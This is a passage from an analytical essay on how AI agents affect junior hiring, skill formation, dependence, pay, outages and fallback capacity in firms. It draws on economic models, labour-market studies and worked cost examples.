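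Careers above the threshold are always viable, and those below it may be too. At a ratio of 2, the senior loses only 6%. If AI also raised a fully trained person's output from 300 to about 313, the ratio would be 2.09 and the senior would be as well off as before. The arrangement breaks down as the ratio approaches 1. If recruiting and setting up a trainee cost her 500, she would take one on at a ratio of 2 but not at 1.2.

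The trainee's column also rises as the ratio falls, because he gets more knowledge at the start and becomes independent sooner, and the losses fall on people who are not hired.

The key assumption is that trainees can't pay in cash, can't commit to paying later and are free to leave. If trainees could borrow against their future earnings, their training wouldn't have to depend on routine work. The simplified version also lets the senior bring the trainee up to 150 at once and for free, which is probably its least realistic feature. In most jobs, people learn enough to be useful by doing routine work. If a firm had to pay for those years of learning without getting useful work in return, a ratio of 2 would look much worse than it does in the table.

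The minimum level also keeps rising. A trainee whose knowledge grows by 10% a year will fall behind an AI system that improves faster, and a firm that expects this has another reason not to start training. Garicano similarly expects what he calls the "supervision threshold" to keep rising. People whose skill is below it compete with AI and can't supervise it, while those above it can use AI to do much more.

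### Knowledge that passes from person to person

Stopping junior training may make sense for an individual firm and still leave everyone worse off. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, studies this with a model in which people spend the first half of their careers as novices and the second half as experts. Experts have tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that is hard to write down. Firms need both routine work and expertise, and either novices or machines can do the routine work.

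Novices who do routine work meet experts and learn from the best one they meet. They also have ideas of their own, and they become experts using either their own idea or what they learned, whichever is better. Growth comes from both sources. When machines do more of the routine work, fewer novices meet experts, and the next generation knows less.

Firms in the model automate more entry-level work than is good for society because they don't receive the full value of training novices. Novices accept lower wages in return for learning, but they have no savings, so there is a limit to how much pay they can give up. The people they would have taught twenty years later would also have benefited, but can't pay the firm for the training.

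Ide gives a rough estimate of what this could cost the United States, where output per person has grown by about 2% a year. In the formula below, *a* is the share of entry-level tasks that AI automates, *x* is the share of growth that comes from people learning from one another (65%), θ measures how much experts differ in skill (0.5), and *T* is the length of each career stage (20 years). Growth falls each year by

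100 × 1.02 × [1 − (1 − *ax*^(1/θ))^(θ/*T*)] percentage points.

Ide estimates that annual growth would fall by about 0.05 percentage points if AI automates 5% of entry-level tasks, and by about 0.35 points if it automates 30%. Ide combines the larger loss with a forecast by other economists that AI will raise productivity once, by 7%. The slower growth cancels that gain within 20 years and leaves output in 2100 about 14% lower than it would have been without AI.

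The key assumption is that experts pass on their knowledge only by working with junior staff, and that every entry-level task involves some of that contact. Ide accepts that some tasks are too menial to teach anything, and automating those would be harmless. The estimate also leaves out any help AI gives to innovation, which looks like a large omission given what AI has done in mathematics this year. I would treat the figures as showing that a small yearly loss can outweigh a large one-off gain, not as a forecast.

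AI could also replace some of the lost contact. Ide considers AI "co-pilots" that give experts knowledge they would once have needed experience to gain. These help people who learned too little as novices, but they also give novices less reason to learn.

Catalini and colleagues make a similar argument about the people who check AI's work, warning of a "missing junior loop". They treat expertise as a stock, so fewer juniors doing routine work today means fewer checkers later, while the amount of work to check grows. The argument assumes that people build expertise mainly through routine work. The trials of skill formation give this some support, since people who let AI do the task learned less. But Catalini and colleagues also expect practice in AI simulations to speed up learning, and if that works well enough, the loss of routine junior work matters less.

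The damage from hiring fewer trainees would take years to show. Suppose a firm needs 100 people who can supervise its agents. Each works for 25 years after qualifying, so four leave each year and four trainees replace them. Training takes five years. If the firm halves its intake today, it saves money immediately and still has 100 supervisors for the next five years, because the trainees it has already hired keep qualifying. After that it loses two supervisors a year. If it sees the problem in year ten, when 90 are left, and goes back to hiring four trainees a year, the number still falls to 80 because the first of them take five years to qualify.

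Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who developed their judgment before AI existed. A firm's results this year are therefore weak evidence that it can do without trainees.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The newest payroll evidence is consistent with firms hiring fewer juniors. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by exposure, an estimate of how many of their tasks AI can do or speed up, and splits them into five groups.

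Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

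Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs left or lost them no more often than before. The declines in employment are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use the chatbot Claude to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing the routine work that juniors do.

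Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, and one of their own checks gives a good reason for caution. They compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and then adjusted for other differences between them:

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Working from home | 15.2 points |
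| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and chance could explain the 8 points that remain after all three adjustments. Exposed jobs tend to need a degree, so if employers cut back on graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, the unadjusted gap would overstate AI's effect. But AI may hurt graduates because it is good at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the real effect. These data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

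*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), by two economists at Google, attributes the fall in jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI to rising interest rates. Job postings in those occupations peaked in March and April 2022, at least six months before ChatGPT's release, when the Federal Reserve had just started its sharpest series of rate rises in forty years. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance and professional services, which are sensitive to borrowing costs, compared with under 2% in the least exposed. In software engineering and customer service, the two occupations the paper examines, nearly half of the fall in employment had happened by June 2023, when few companies had AI tools that could replace workers.

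They also explain how a general hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires and fires nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

This is a good explanation of the early decline, but I find it less convincing for the later one, since the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for them. They also found that the rate at which workers age out of the group hasn't changed much, and that hiring fell by more than ageing can explain. But young people's weak job prospects have causes other than AI. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young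 Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of the weakness between April 2023 and December 2025 to fewer job openings overall, and a smaller share to demand related to AI.

Evidence from Denmark also shows less hiring. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compared employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with each firm's earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms was 11% below trend relative to firms that reported no AI use. They had hired less but had not laid off more workers. Their employment was 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below in others.

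The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. Larger firms that adopted AI kept their total staff numbers on trend but moved employment away from exposed occupations. Bonin and colleagues make no causal claim, because a firm that decides to use AI may also have decided to stay small. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations, while firms that used AI heavily had about as many staff as other firms.

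IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports a Bank of Korea analysis in which employment of South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 94% of the losses, but they added 173,000 workers in their fifties. South Korea also has fewer young people each year, which must account for some of the loss.

None of these studies separates the effect of agents from that of chatbots and other AI, and agents became common only near the end of the period. The studies also measure hiring, not training. Garicano and Rayo's model predicts that juniors who do get hired will finish their training sooner when the ratio is low. Testing that would require data on how quickly firms promote them.

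### What employers say about hiring

Interviews with employers help explain why hiring has changed while the number of jobs has changed little. For *Working with AI*, a report Anthropic published in November 2026, three researchers held 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Anthropic's products, including law practices, hedge funds, dental groups and a trucking firm. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, only two companies said that AI had fully eliminated a role and put someone out of work. About two-thirds said they hired fewer people than they would have without AI. Ten hired more because of it, mostly to install and support AI systems.

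TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* gives much lower figures for the same report, with about 11% of organisations reducing hiring and 2% reporting layoffs. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), a Hungarian account, also gives the two-thirds figure. On either set of figures, layoffs were rare and slower hiring was more common. The companies were all Anthropic customers who had kept using its products, so firms that tried AI and gave up are missing. An employer's guess at how many people it would otherwise have hired is also hard to check, particularly for the six AI start-ups that thought they would otherwise need four times as many.

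Outside contractors lost more work than employees did. Nine firms cut contracted work such as software development, customer support and office administration, and one financial company stopped using well over a hundred contractors abroad. According to an explanation reported by Qubit, companies had already described these tasks precisely enough to give them to an outsider, which also made them easy to give to an AI system. The same is true of much junior work, since a manager who can write clear instructions for a trainee's first month can often give them to an agent.

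The firms that gained most had reorganised jobs around AI. Some gave one person or a small team responsibility for a whole process, so software developers also helped plan the product and talked to customers. Others moved people from work that AI had taken over to work it still did badly, such as dealing with clients. These broader jobs suit people who already know the business, because a new graduate would be responsible for a whole process before learning any of its parts.

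Firms also depend on their experts to set up the automation, and the experts don't always cooperate. One company wanted to double its expert reviewers' output with an automated approval process. The reviewers resisted, and managers considered offering them gift cards. Qubit quotes a person who compared building such a system to digging one's own grave. If experts think a trainee with an agent could one day replace them more cheaply, they also have less reason to teach. The models above leave this out because they assume seniors receive the trainee's work in return for teaching.

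At Anthropic, which uses agents heavily, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires, according to an internal study described in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that by August 2026, agents directed by employees worked about six times as many hours as the employees did. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

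The percentages exaggerate the loss of junior jobs at Anthropic itself. The company tripled in size in a year, and if its technical hiring had tripled too, 9% would be as many junior hires as 27% was before. A company that made the same change without growing would hire two-thirds fewer juniors. Anthropic's managers now look for autonomy and judgment more than for particular technical skills. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, co-founder Jack Clark says the company is hiring more people with a lot of experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

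### What happens to pay

The pay of experienced and junior workers has mostly not diverged so far, as one would expect if experienced people had become more valuable and juniors less so. Bonin and colleagues found no change in wages at Danish firms that adopted AI, and in US payroll records the number of jobs has adjusted but base pay has not. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that base pay leaves out bonuses and shares. Firms may well be rewarding scarce senior staff in those forms.

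*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) offers a way to think about how pay might change. It defines expertise as the knowledge or competence needed to reach a particular goal. Expertise earns money only if it is scarce and the goal has market value. Crossing guards and air traffic controllers both stop people from being hit by moving vehicles, but the median crossing guard in the US earns $36,370 a year and the median controller earns $137,380. Most adults could quickly learn to be a crossing guard, but few could do the controller's job.

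Automation can raise or lower pay, depending on which tasks it removes. If the remaining tasks need more expertise on average, fewer people can do the job, so wages tend to rise and employment tends to fall. If they need less, more people can do it, and the opposite tends to happen.

Suppose the monthly report consists of five tasks, which need expertise from 1 (anyone could do it) to 5 (only an experienced analyst could):

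| Task | Expertise needed | If the agent does the routine work | If the agent does the difficult work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying figures from the ledger | 1 | Agent | Analyst |
| Formatting tables | 1 | Agent | Analyst |
| Reconciling accounts | 3 | Agent | Analyst |
| Explaining differences from the budget | 4 | Analyst | Agent |
| Deciding how to treat the settlement | 5 | Analyst | Agent |
| **Average for the analyst** | **2.8** | **4.5** | **1.7** |

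When an agent takes over an analyst's routine work, the remaining job requires more expertise. Graduates who could once have started by copying figures no longer qualify, and the people who do qualify can ask for higher pay. When the agent takes over the difficult work instead, almost anyone could do what is left. Supervising an agent can become this kind of job, even though no sensible firm would keep a person just to copy figures. An approver who clicks "yes" on a finished report, and is not expected to find anything wrong with it, needs little expertise even though the report itself is difficult.

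Pay for supervising agents will probably depend on whether the employer needs the supervisor to catch errors. A senior auditor who checks an agent's analysis for errors needs all her existing expertise and some knowledge of how agents fail. That skill is scarce and will become scarcer if firms train fewer juniors. A person who only passes an agent's questions on to someone else is easy to replace. The two might have the same job title, and an employer who can't tell which of them catches more errors may pay them the same.

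Rousse and Scapini (2026) describe an expert who directs AI systems and judges the quality of work he might be unable to do himself. If such experts are common, supervising agents might not require years of practice at the underlying work, and pay could stay modest. The experiment on silent defects gives some reason to doubt this, since programming knowledge helped participants and practice at delegating didn't. Rousse and Scapini themselves worry that the entry-level jobs where people learned to judge quality are disappearing.

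Catalini and colleagues predict instead that pay will fall for work that is difficult but easy to measure, however prestigious it is and however long people trained for it. Higher pay would go to people whose results are hard to measure and to those who accept liability for what agents produce. On this view, the analyst would earn little for doing the reconciliation, even though it took her years to learn, but could earn a lot for signing the report and accepting liability for it.

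That only helps her if she can bargain over it. The article about Sinda Khenine, the Electrolux engineer who directs several agents, has "Without Getting Manager Pay" in its title. An employer with a choice of applicants can add the responsibility to the job without raising the salary. A supervisor who answers for an agent's mistakes has a much better case for more money if few people can do the checking, because a rival firm will need her too.

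## How reliance becomes dependence

An analyst's reliance on her agent becomes dependence when she can no longer write the monthly report without it. People usually become dependent without deciding to. They hand over a task because the agent does it well, practise a little less, and then have more reason to hand over the next one. A firm can become dependent in the same way, and then has little to fall back on if the supplier raises its price or switches the agent off.

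### How skill and delegation feed each other

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) describes this loop with two equations. The model follows one person through a long run of similar tasks, while the earlier model of delegating and checking, which both researchers also worked on, covered a single task.

Her skill θ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance, and *p* is the share of tasks she delegates. The AI has a fixed skill *a* on the same scale. The loss from a piece of work is the square of the distance from perfect skill, so someone with a skill of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.25 and someone with 0.8 has a loss of 0.04. Her skill changes at the rate

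θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ].

The first term in the brackets is practice. She learns from the tasks she does herself, and learns faster when she still has a lot to learn. The second term is disuse. Her skill fades with the share of tasks she hands over, and Δ sets how strongly. The factor in front slows the change when her skill is close to 0 or 1. The share she delegates changes at the rate

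κ*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − *a*)²].

The term in brackets is her own loss minus the AI's. She delegates more when the AI does better than she does and less when it does worse. κ sets how quickly she adjusts.

If she ignores the AI's results and always delegates the same share *p* of her tasks, her skill settles where practice and disuse balance, at (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p* + Δ*p*), where Δ is the decay strength. With a decay strength of 2, her skill ends up at 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third, if she delegates half her tasks, and at 0.82 if she delegates a tenth. Her starting skill makes no difference in the long run.

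The share she starts with matters once she adjusts it to the results. Suppose she and the AI both have a skill of 0.5, so at first she has no reason to change how much she delegates. If she delegates 30% of her tasks, practice adds 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and disuse takes away 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30. Her skill rises above the AI's, so she delegates less and gets more practice, until she eventually does everything herself, perfectly. If she delegates 40%, practice adds 0.30 and disuse takes away 0.40. Her skill falls below the AI's, so she delegates more, and she ends up delegating everything with no skill left.

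The two forces are equal when she delegates a third. For a person as skilled as the AI, this tipping point is (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* + Δ*a*). With the same decay strength, it falls to 0.2 ÷ 1.8, or about 11%, for an AI of skill 0.8, and to about 5% for an AI of skill 0.9.

People with less skill than the AI have a lower tipping point, which makes beginners the most vulnerable. Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a better AI never raises anyone's tipping point. The person with a skill of 0.5 could delegate 30% of her tasks to the weaker AI without losing her skill. She would lose it if she delegated the same share to an AI with a skill of 0.8, because her tipping point would then be at most 11%.

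Someone less skilled than the AI would get little warning that she is becoming dependent on it, because at first she can do better work with it than without it. But by the time she would have matched the AI's skill through practice alone, if not sooner, her work falls permanently below what she could have done had she practiced without it. The better the AI, the longer this takes.

### What the model assumes and what would refute it

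Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to describe a mechanism. The decay strength of 2 is a default setting, so neither the one-third figure nor the 11% figure is an estimate for any real job.

Some of the assumptions make dependence look worse than it may be. The model assumes that a person who works without AI eventually reaches perfect skill, so using AI can't give better results in the long run. If she would never have got beyond 0.7 on her own, her loss would have stayed at 0.09, whereas depending on an AI of skill 0.8 gives her a loss of 0.04 for as long as the AI is available. The main version also assumes that she learns nothing from work she delegates. In an extension where she studies the AI's output, and this teaches her half as strongly as disuse erodes her skill, an AI of skill 0.8 leaves her with a skill of 0.27 instead of zero. The equations also leave out the fact that people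 usually relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it.

The assumption that she delegates only when the AI does better work also makes the trap look smaller, because many people delegate to save time. In the second equation, saving time has the same effect as a more skilled AI. If she values the time saved at 0.16 on the loss scale, an AI of skill 0.5 is as attractive to her as one of 0.7. A person of skill 0.7, who does clearly better work than this AI, would then lose her skill if she delegated more than about 18% of her tasks. Overestimating the AI has a similar effect.

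Testing the model would take records of how much each person delegates, how well the AI does on the same tasks, and how well the person does on randomly chosen tasks without it. The choice has to be random because people tend to keep particular tasks for themselves. Researchers could then work out which side of the tipping point each person is on and follow them. Huang and Vishnoi name three findings that would count against the mechanism:

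- The side a person starts on doesn't predict how well she later works without AI.
- Among people who start equally skilled, those who rely on AI more at first are no less skilled later.
- A better AI doesn't move the tipping point in the predicted direction.

Their worked example of this procedure uses made-up data. The trials of skill loss described earlier are relevant to the first equation, since people who let AI do the task often did worse without it. The trials don't show whether people whose skill had fallen then delegated more, which is the half of the loop that would make a modest loss last.

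### How organisations lose know-how

A firm can become dependent even if none of its staff forget anything. The people who know the work retire or change jobs, and a firm that has cut its junior hiring has nobody to replace them. Firms that outsource work face the same problem. The first managers to oversee a contractor used to do the work themselves, but their successors may know it only from the contract.

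In 1990 the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and use it commercially. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, and that firms build much of it as a by-product of their own research and production. A firm that stops doing a kind of work therefore also gets worse at learning about it from others. If the field moves quickly, the firm may fall so far behind that it no longer recognises which developments matter.

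Cohen and Levinthal wrote about research and innovation, but their argument applies fairly well to agents. A finance department that hasn't reconciled accounts for three years will struggle to judge whether a new agent reconciles them better than the old one, or whether the supplier's explanation for an error makes sense. The department can ask another AI system for advice more cheaply than it can hire a consultant, but someone still has to know enough to ask about the right things, such as how the agent treats a one-off settlement.

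### Switching costs and the supplier's bargaining power

Switching costs are what a customer spends to change supplier, apart from the new supplier's price. A firm that changes agents has to rewrite its standing instructions and permission rules, connect the new agent to its ledger and email, and teach its staff to use it.

A firm that changes supplier also has to find out how often the new agent makes mistakes. By Lijo's calculation, the analyst would need 352 error-free drafts in a row to show that an agent is reliable enough to leave unchecked, and the count restarts with each new agent. Suppliers update their models every few months, so a firm can lose some of this evidence even if it never changes supplier.

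The supplier can charge up to the cost of the customer's best alternative. Suppose an agent costs a firm $50,000 a year, a rival offers an equally good one at the same price, and moving would cost $30,000. If the firm wants to recover the moving cost within a year, it would stay at a price of almost $80,000. If it allows three years, the limit is about $60,000.

Suppose there is no rival supplier, and the firm's alternative is to do the work by hand. If its staff still know how, they could take the work back for, say, $150,000 a year, so the supplier can't charge more than that. If they have left and recruiting and training replacements would cost another $100,000, the supplier can charge up to $250,000 in the first year. The ability to do the work by hand is therefore worth up to $100,000 to the firm in that negotiation, even if nobody ever uses it.

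When several suppliers compete, a firm gets much more bargaining power from rivals' prices than from having staff who can do the work by hand. Such staff matter for bargaining if only one agent is good enough for the job, or if the firm has built so much around one agent that switching would cost more than doing the work by hand.

### Latent risk

In this setting, a latent risk is a weakened capability that nobody notices while the agents work. Managers see whether reports arrive on time, how many errors clients find and what the work costs. These measure the person and the agent together, so they can improve while the person's own skill declines. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, someone with no skill left who uses an AI with a capability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04 on days when the AI is available and 1, the worst possible, on days when it isn't.

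Staff turnover hides the problem further. Suppose four people in a department can prepare the monthly report by hand, and each has a one-in-three chance every year of leaving or losing the ability. After five years there is a 57% chance that nobody is left who can do it, even though the report looks the same as it did in the first year.

The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* applies the same reasoning to the law. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but a rule can only ensure that a person is able to intervene, not that she will know when to. A firm could meet the formal requirement by having a reviewer for every decision while its reviewers' knowledge fades. The article asks whether the reviewer could still do the job without the AI, and says that in many cases today "the honest answer is no". It gives no figures, and few firms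 could supply any, because a skill that nobody uses leaves no records.

### What happened when access failed

Outages are the closest thing to a test of dependence, and they have become more common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an analysis of problems that US users reported between January 2025 and April 2026. Ookla, which measures internet performance, counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had a combined six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

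The increase is probably smaller than it looks. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, and Ookla compared each day's reports with the median for the whole period. Hardly anyone reported problems with Claude in early 2025, so its median was low, and as more people used it, reports could more easily exceed ten times that median. ChatGPT had only two such days in the later quarter, and its reliability seems to have improved.

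The incidents below all happened in 2026. The durations come from the companies' own accounts, and in most cases only some users lost access.

| Date | What failed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex | 2¼ hours |
| 12 June to 1 July | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days |
| 23 July | ChatGPT, Codex and file features | 6¾ hours, with a partial recovery |
| 25 July | ChatGPT and Codex | 51 minutes, then 34 minutes |
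| 3 September | ChatGPT, Claude and Grok at about the same time | From about half an hour (ChatGPT's first fault) to 3½ hours (parts of Grok) |
| 13 November | Claude, twice | 2 hours, then 2½ hours |

The causes of the outages were mostly ordinary. OpenAI (2026) traced the long July outage to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, whose automatic protection against attacks then caused a second wave of disruption. OpenAI blamed the outage two days later on an incompatible configuration update. During the early June outage, OpenAI found that its systems had wrongly rejected requests to Codex.

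Most people could wait out an interruption of an hour or two. On 25 July, the German site digital-magazin.de reported in *ChatGPT Ausfall* (2026) that its own agents, some of which ran on Codex, had stopped, come back and stopped again. The article says that people can still work without AI, though with some discomfort. The editors kept updating it during the outage, so at least that part of their work continued, though they may have had other AI tools to help.

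Outages do more damage to work nobody is watching. When several Claude models failed on a Sunday night in August, one user quoted in Hindustan Times' *Claude down?* predicted that people with agent workflows running would "find their work undone in the morning". A person writing a document notices the failure immediately and can change plans, but someone who is asleep while their agents run loses the whole night's work.

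The September outage showed the limits of using a second supplier as protection. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but rarely affect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok together. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several companies, also had problems, which it blamed on the failures at Grok and Claude (International Business Times Australia, *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*). Google's Gemini had a much smaller disruption.

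Nobody has confirmed a common cause for the outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a routing error, Anthropic found an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. But SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so other companies' services evidently relied on that site too.

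Shared sites and suppliers can make a backup much less reliable. Suppose two services are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, they are down together for less than an hour a year. If a tenth of one service's downtime coincides with the other's, they are down together for nearly nine hours. Luke Kehoe, Ookla's lead analyst, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) that firms using AI inherit the risks of the underlying cloud companies as well as those of the AI provider.

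The manual backup may also depend on a service that has failed. Claude's two outages on Friday 13 November coincided with a global failure of Microsoft 365. Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* reports that the Microsoft failure also cut Claude's connection to users' email and calendars. An analyst who decided to finish her report by hand that day might have been unable to send it.

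### When a supplier or a government withdraws a model

The longest interruption was caused by a government order rather than a technical fault. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Hindustan Times' *In a first, Anthropic pulls two key AI models* describes this as apparently the first time a leading AI company had taken a publicly released model offline on US government instructions.

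NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* presents the episode as a shock to businesses around the world. Chandrakant Agrawal, who runs the Indian technology company AppSquadz, told NDTV that a sudden restriction can disrupt whole business processes that firms have redesigned around AI. He is right about the risk, but firms were not very exposed to it this time. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so they had little time to forget their earlier ways of working. Customers could also return to the Claude models they had used the week before, since the order didn't cover them. A government order against a model that firms had built their processes around for a year would be far more disruptive.

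Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new safety filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the filter blocks the technique that had worried the government, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Subscribers on several plans could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, and after that only with usage credits. A firm that had planned its costs around the June terms would have had to recalculate them.

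Access also depended on where the customer was. A set of US organisations got Mythos 5 back first, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its other partners. The European Union had obtained access to Mythos only that month, and a spokesman said the episode reinforced Europe's need for "technological sovereignty". Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A firm can negotiate price with its supplier but has almost no influence over government restrictions like these.

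Suppliers also retire models for their own reasons. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users after protests, and removed it again in February 2026. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reports that more than 20,000 people signed a petition to keep it. Many of them regarded the model as a companion, and a newer model didn't replace what they valued. Firms have a similar but less emotional problem if they have tuned their instructions and checks to an old model's quirks.

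None of these accounts measures how well people did their jobs while the agents were unavailable. The interruptions show that access can fail for a few hours several times a year, and occasionally for weeks. They provide little evidence of how many firms could have carried on by hand, because most firms either had a shorter wait or could use a similar model.

### Fallback capacity as insurance

Keeping people able to do the work by hand costs money every year and pays off only if the agents fail. Suppose a firm's agents process customer orders, and the firm keeps three employees in practice by having each process orders by hand for ten days a year. At $400 a day, this costs $12,000 a year.

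When the agents are down, the firm loses $10,000 per working day if nobody can do the work and $3,000 if the three employees can handle the urgent orders, so the fallback saves $7,000 a day. Suppose short outages add up to two working days a year, and each year there is a 5% chance of losing access for 15 working days, slightly longer than the Fable 5 suspension. The firm can then expect to be without the agents for 2 + 0.05 × 15 = 2.75 working days a year. Over those days the fallback saves $19,250, comfortably more than it costs.

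The answer changes with fairly ordinary differences between firms. The break-even point is 1.7 lost days a year, or $12,000 ÷ $7,000.

| Situation | Expected days lost per year | Yearly saving from the fallback | Worth $12,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work is urgent, one supplier | 2.75 | $19,250 | Yes |
| Work is urgent, one supplier, but the fallback works only half the time | 2.75 | $9,625 | No |
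| Work is urgent, and a second supplier covers half the lost days | 1.375 | $9,625 | No |
| Work is urgent, and a second supplier covers 90% of the lost days | 0.275 | $1,925 | No |
| Work can wait until a short outage is over | 0.75 | $5,250 | No |

Latent risk puts a firm in the second row. Managers may believe they have a fallback because three employees used to do the work, and keep paying for it without checking whether those employees still can. They could find out by running a one-day trial without the agents. How often staff need to practise depends on how quickly the particular skill fades.

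These calculations leave out some of the benefits. An employee who still processes orders by hand is also better at spotting an agent's mistakes on normal days. If that prevents one extra $10,000 mistake a year, the fallback is worth $15,250 to the firm whose work can wait, and the answer in the last row becomes yes. For many firms, catching mistakes is probably a better reason to keep the skill than preparing for outages.

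A firm that couldn't survive a bad year may also sensibly pay more for a fallback than the fallback saves on average, for the same reason that people insure their houses. A 15-day interruption would cost this firm $150,000 without the fallback and $45,000 with it. If it has $100,000 in the bank, it could cover only the smaller loss. It also can't count on hiring temporary staff in an emergency, because other firms would be looking for the same people during a widespread failure.

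Paying to keep people in practice as a fallback makes little sense when the work can wait, when another agent can take over and rarely fails at the same time, or when someone could relearn the task before the deadline. The same is true when people could never keep up with the volume. If agents process 5,000 orders a day and three employees can manage 150, practice is worthwhile only if a small number of urgent orders account for most of the loss when the agents fail. Otherwise the money is better spent on a second supplier.

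A firm's decision not to keep a fallback can also make sense for the firm but harm other people. If a payroll company's agents fail for a week, the company may lose a few clients, while thousands of its clients' employees can't pay their rent on time. The company counts only the lost clients, so it may reasonably decide against a fallback that the employees would gladly have paid for.

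## Ways of organising work that keep control and skill

A firm that keeps people who can do its agents' work must still decide what those people do while the agents run. Their daily work affects both how many mistakes they catch and how much skill they keep. Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to organise it, some for the companies that build agents and others for the firms that use them. They argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities it requires, so a tired supervisor is a poor judge of whether she is still paying attention. They therefore see an advantage in measures that don't depend on her judgement in the moment, such as breaks, audits and planted errors. Their paper doesn't test these measures, though other researchers have tested a few, mostly in short experiments.

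Mitchell and colleagues also argue against the idea that people will simply adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, which would make most of the measures unnecessary. People judge a search engine's results themselves, whereas with an agent they have to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. This distinction is sound, but their evidence that people aren't adapting is weaker, because it relies on self-reports and on a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI.

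### Asking for approval where mistakes are costly

Every approval request uses some of the supervisor's attention, so a firm should save requests for actions that could do serious or lasting harm. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes sorting tasks partly by whether they can be undone. Sending an email or deleting a database is permanent, unlike drafting the email or flagging a database entry. Singapore's government framework for agents lists similar triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user.

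Suppose an agent pays a firm's suppliers. A person who costs $60 an hour takes five minutes to check an invoice, so each check costs $5. The agent gets 0.5% of invoices wrong and the person catches 80% of those errors, so one check in 250 prevents a mistake. Checking is therefore worthwhile if a mistake costs more than $1,250. If regular suppliers return 90% of any overpayment, checking their invoices is worthwhile only for overpayments above $12,500. Money sent to a fraudster's account is rarely recovered, so the threshold for fraudulent payments stays at $1,250.

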